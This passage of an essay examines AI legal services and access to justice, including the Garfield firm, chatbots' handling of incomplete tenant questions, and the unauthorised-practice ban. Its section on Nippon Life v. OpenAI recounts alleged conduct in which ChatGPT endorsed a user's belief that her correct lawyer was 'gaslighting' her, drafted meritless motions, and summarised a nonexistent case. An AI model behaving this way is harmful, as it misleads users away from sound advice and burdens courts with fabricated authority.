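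Li said the case turned on the existence and terms of an oral agreement, and that the advocacy remained "a fundamentally human exercise". So the win is evidence that Garfield can prepare a case to a standard that a barrister can use and the other side's lawyers can't easily fault, but it is weaker evidence of the drafts' legal quality. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* notes that the court has not published its judgment, and Young's observation that the judge made no comment on the papers is weak evidence of her opinion of them. Witness statements also need more care than letters, because a model can easily make a hesitant recollection sound certain, and the witness has to defend the wording under questioning.

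Young says that Taquidir could not afford lawyers and that there would have been no case without Garfield. If so, this is a real gain in access to justice. Taquidir got a judgment for the full sum, a kind of gain that the American studies of self-represented plaintiffs could hardly observe.

However, a debt recovery service helps whoever is owed money. Garfield's users range from sole traders to large corporations, and Young says law firms quickly saw that it would let them bring more small debt claims without hiring staff. Some of the people they sue will have no lawyer. Young argues that defendants benefit too, because they receive a properly presented claim instead of a muddled one. A clear claim does help them, but a defendant with a good defence still needs help to state it. Young has mentioned claims about poor housing repairs as a possible next step, where the typical client would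 be a tenant.

Other AI firms have followed. Rose (2026) reports in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that Lawfairy completed its first case for a consumer by helping a Swiss citizen get a British visa. Conclusive Legal, which describes itself as "human first" and offers fixed-price litigation, opened on 24 November 2026, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

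### What a tenant leaves out

Most people with a legal problem will not find a specialised service for it, but they already have a general chatbot on their phones. Scores on legal tests are a poor guide to how much it will help them. Lou and Shin treat those scores as an upper limit, because a lawyer has already tidied the facts in the test questions. Access to justice depends on how well the same model handles whatever a worried person types.

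Lou and Shin draw on research from before chatbots to show what such people leave out. Court clerks and chief judges surveyed by the Federal Judicial Center complained that self-represented litigants omitted important information or buried it in a long story. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay people and lawyers wrote up claims from the same facts. Retired judges rated the claims without knowing who had written each one, and they scored the lay versions lower overall, though there were exceptions on both sides. Research suggests that language models handle this kind of input badly. They are worse at using a fact from the middle of a long prompt than one at the start or end, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points when a prompt leaves out something they need.

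The tenant with the $1,800 deposit might type this:

> my landlord is keeping my whole deposit to repaint but i lived there 4 years so thats normal wear and tear right?? can he do that

Nothing in the message is false. A model could reply, correctly, that landlords generally can't charge for ordinary wear, that four years is a long time for a coat of paint, and that she should collect photographs and write a firm letter. It might offer to draft the letter. She would probably be pleased with this answer, but it would lead her into an argument she could lose about the condition of her walls.

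The tenant's stronger argument is that the landlord missed his deadline, which would make the condition of the walls irrelevant. To find that argument, the model needs to know her state, when she moved out, when and how she sent her new address, and the date of the landlord's letter. She hasn't mentioned any of these because she thinks the dispute is about paint. An exam question on the same problem would give the dates at the start, so a model that answered it perfectly might still advise her to look for photographs.

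A guess can be worse than an omission. If the model assumes that she never gave the landlord her address, it may tell her to send it now and wait 30 days. That would delay her claim, and the landlord could later cite the new letter as a sign that even she didn't think the text counted. Or suppose she has heard of the deadline and writes that it ran out on 30 April, 30 days after she moved out. A model that accepts this will draft a letter that reaches the right result but misstates the rule, and the landlord's lawyer will notice. Under the statute, the 30 days start only once she has given her address.

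When Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools, the tools were fairly good at correcting mistakes that users stated outright. But if a user leaves out a fact, the tool has to ask for it. This is easier for a narrow service like Garfield, which can ask every client for much the same information because every debt claim needs it. A general chatbot first has to recognise that a question about paint may involve a deadline.

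Lou and Shin's experiment doesn't test this part of their argument. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a set of law school exam questions. In some versions they added a typing error every two, three or four words. In others they surrounded the question with up to 60 sentences describing beautiful scenery, or scattered such sentences through it. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed, but every version still contained the facts needed to answer the question. The models are also small, cheap and well behind current ones, and few people make a typing error every two words. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a starting point and call for larger tests.

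The argument is more convincing than the experiment, because it rests on something any lawyer who has interviewed clients will recognise. How much the argument matters in 2026 depends on how often current models ask a question before they answer. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by removing one decisive fact from each of several hundred exam questions and counting how often a model asks for it.

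### The ban on unauthorised practice

A neighbour with no law licence who gave the tenant the same advice and drafted her letter might be breaking the law. American states forbid people without a licence to practise law for others, and they define legal practice broadly. In Illinois, it includes preparing court papers and, in general, giving clients legal advice, even if the adviser never appears in court. People may represent themselves, and courts have generally allowed the sale of legal guides and blank forms. A chatbot is hard to classify because it is a product for the general public, like a legal guide, but writes about one person's facts, as an adviser would.

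The ban is narrower in England, where anyone may give legal advice but only authorised people and firms may conduct litigation for someone else. Garfield needed authorisation because it conducts litigation for others.

The history of the American ban supports both its defenders and its critics. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) points out that many states once let almost anyone practise law. New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Other states were stricter. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a paper signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, and said the rule protected against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". By the late 1800s lawyers faced competition from companies that did legal work, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations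 from providing legal services.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

A lawsuit in the federal court in Chicago is among the first over whether the ban covers a chatbot. The following account comes from the insurer's complaint, Nippon Life (2026), which no court has yet tested.

Graciela Dela Torre sued Nippon Life over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case. Her lawyer replied that the settlement she had signed made this impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT concluded that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion ChatGPT had drafted to reopen the case. The judge refused three weeks later, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason".

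She kept filing, and Nippon Life counts 21 other motions in the first case and 44 motions and similar papers in a second lawsuit. One of her papers cites *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, a decision that does not exist. The volume and page given lead to a dispute about overtime pay. The complaint reproduces an exchange in which ChatGPT summarised the nonexistent decision.

Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the court process, and practised law without a licence. According to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*, the insurer wants $10 million in punitive damages and an order stopping ChatGPT from giving legal advice to individuals.

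OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) describes its argument that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. OpenAI also argues that people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible for that misuse. It calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that improves access to justice but cannot have the knowledge or intent that the interference claim requires. Since October 2025, OpenAI's terms have forbidden users to seek tailored legal advice without a licensed professional. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

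OpenAI can praise ChatGPT's legal work and also describe it as a mere predictor of words without contradicting itself, although Kalish thinks the two positions conflict. A book of legal forms is useful to people without lawyers, and it has no intentions. Nippon Life's better reply is that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its product. The insurer still has to show that OpenAI knew about this particular settlement. Dela Torre described the settlement in her chats, and Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI was aware of them because it monitors conversations. Automated monitoring of millions of users seems to fall far short of knowing about one contract.

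Kalish points out that Nippon Life based its unlicensed-practice claim on the older Illinois statute about unlicensed individuals, although the 1917 ban on corporations practising law is the obvious fit. The judge might therefore reject the claim without deciding whether a chatbot can practise law. The National Law Review notes that the abuse-of-process claim doesn't depend on that question, so OpenAI could defeat the unlicensed-practice claim and still face a trial.

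### Keeping the ban or loosening it

Dela Torre's case is one of the strongest examples defenders of the ban could cite. She had a lawyer, he was right, and a model's answer helped persuade her to dismiss him. The usual defence of chatbots, that bad help is better than none, doesn't apply to someone who already had good help. The mistake also burdened others, including the insurer and the court. A licensed lawyer must also keep a client's secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, and the regulator can stop him practising. After *Heppner*, she can't be sure that her chats with a model are private.

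Critics of the ban can point to the tenant. No lawyer is likely to take an $1,800 case, so a rule that allows only lawyers to advise her would probably leave her with no advice. She may get the paint answer from a chatbot, and it could still help her recover some of her money. The order that Nippon Life wants would take that help away to prevent another case like Dela Torre's. It would also make little difference to anyone determined to sue, who could describe the same facts to a chatbot and ask for help with "a letter". Courts can already deal with a litigant who files dozens of baseless motions without affecting anyone else.

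The disagreement depends partly on how many people chatbots talk out of following good advice, compared with how many they help who would otherwise have had none, and the complaint in one lawsuit isn't enough to tell. Shah and Levy's finding that more self-represented plaintiffs now settle early is modest evidence for the critics. There are also options between banning legal advice from software and allowing all of it. The English regulator let Garfield operate on condition that someone who could lose their licence is responsible for its mistakes. OpenAI's terms instead make users responsible for relying on advice that the program will still often give.

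Chien and Kim propose two ways for American states to move closer to the English approach. One is a regulatory sandbox, in which approved providers offer services that the ordinary rules would forbid while the regulator watches the results. Utah's Supreme Court opened one for legal services in 2020. The other is a voluntary seal of approval for legal aid bots, which would at least help the tenant choose between them. To make the seal useful, the certifier should test the bots with messages like the one about the paint rather than tidy exam questions, and fail any bot that drafts the letter without asking when she moved out and how she gave the landlord her new address.
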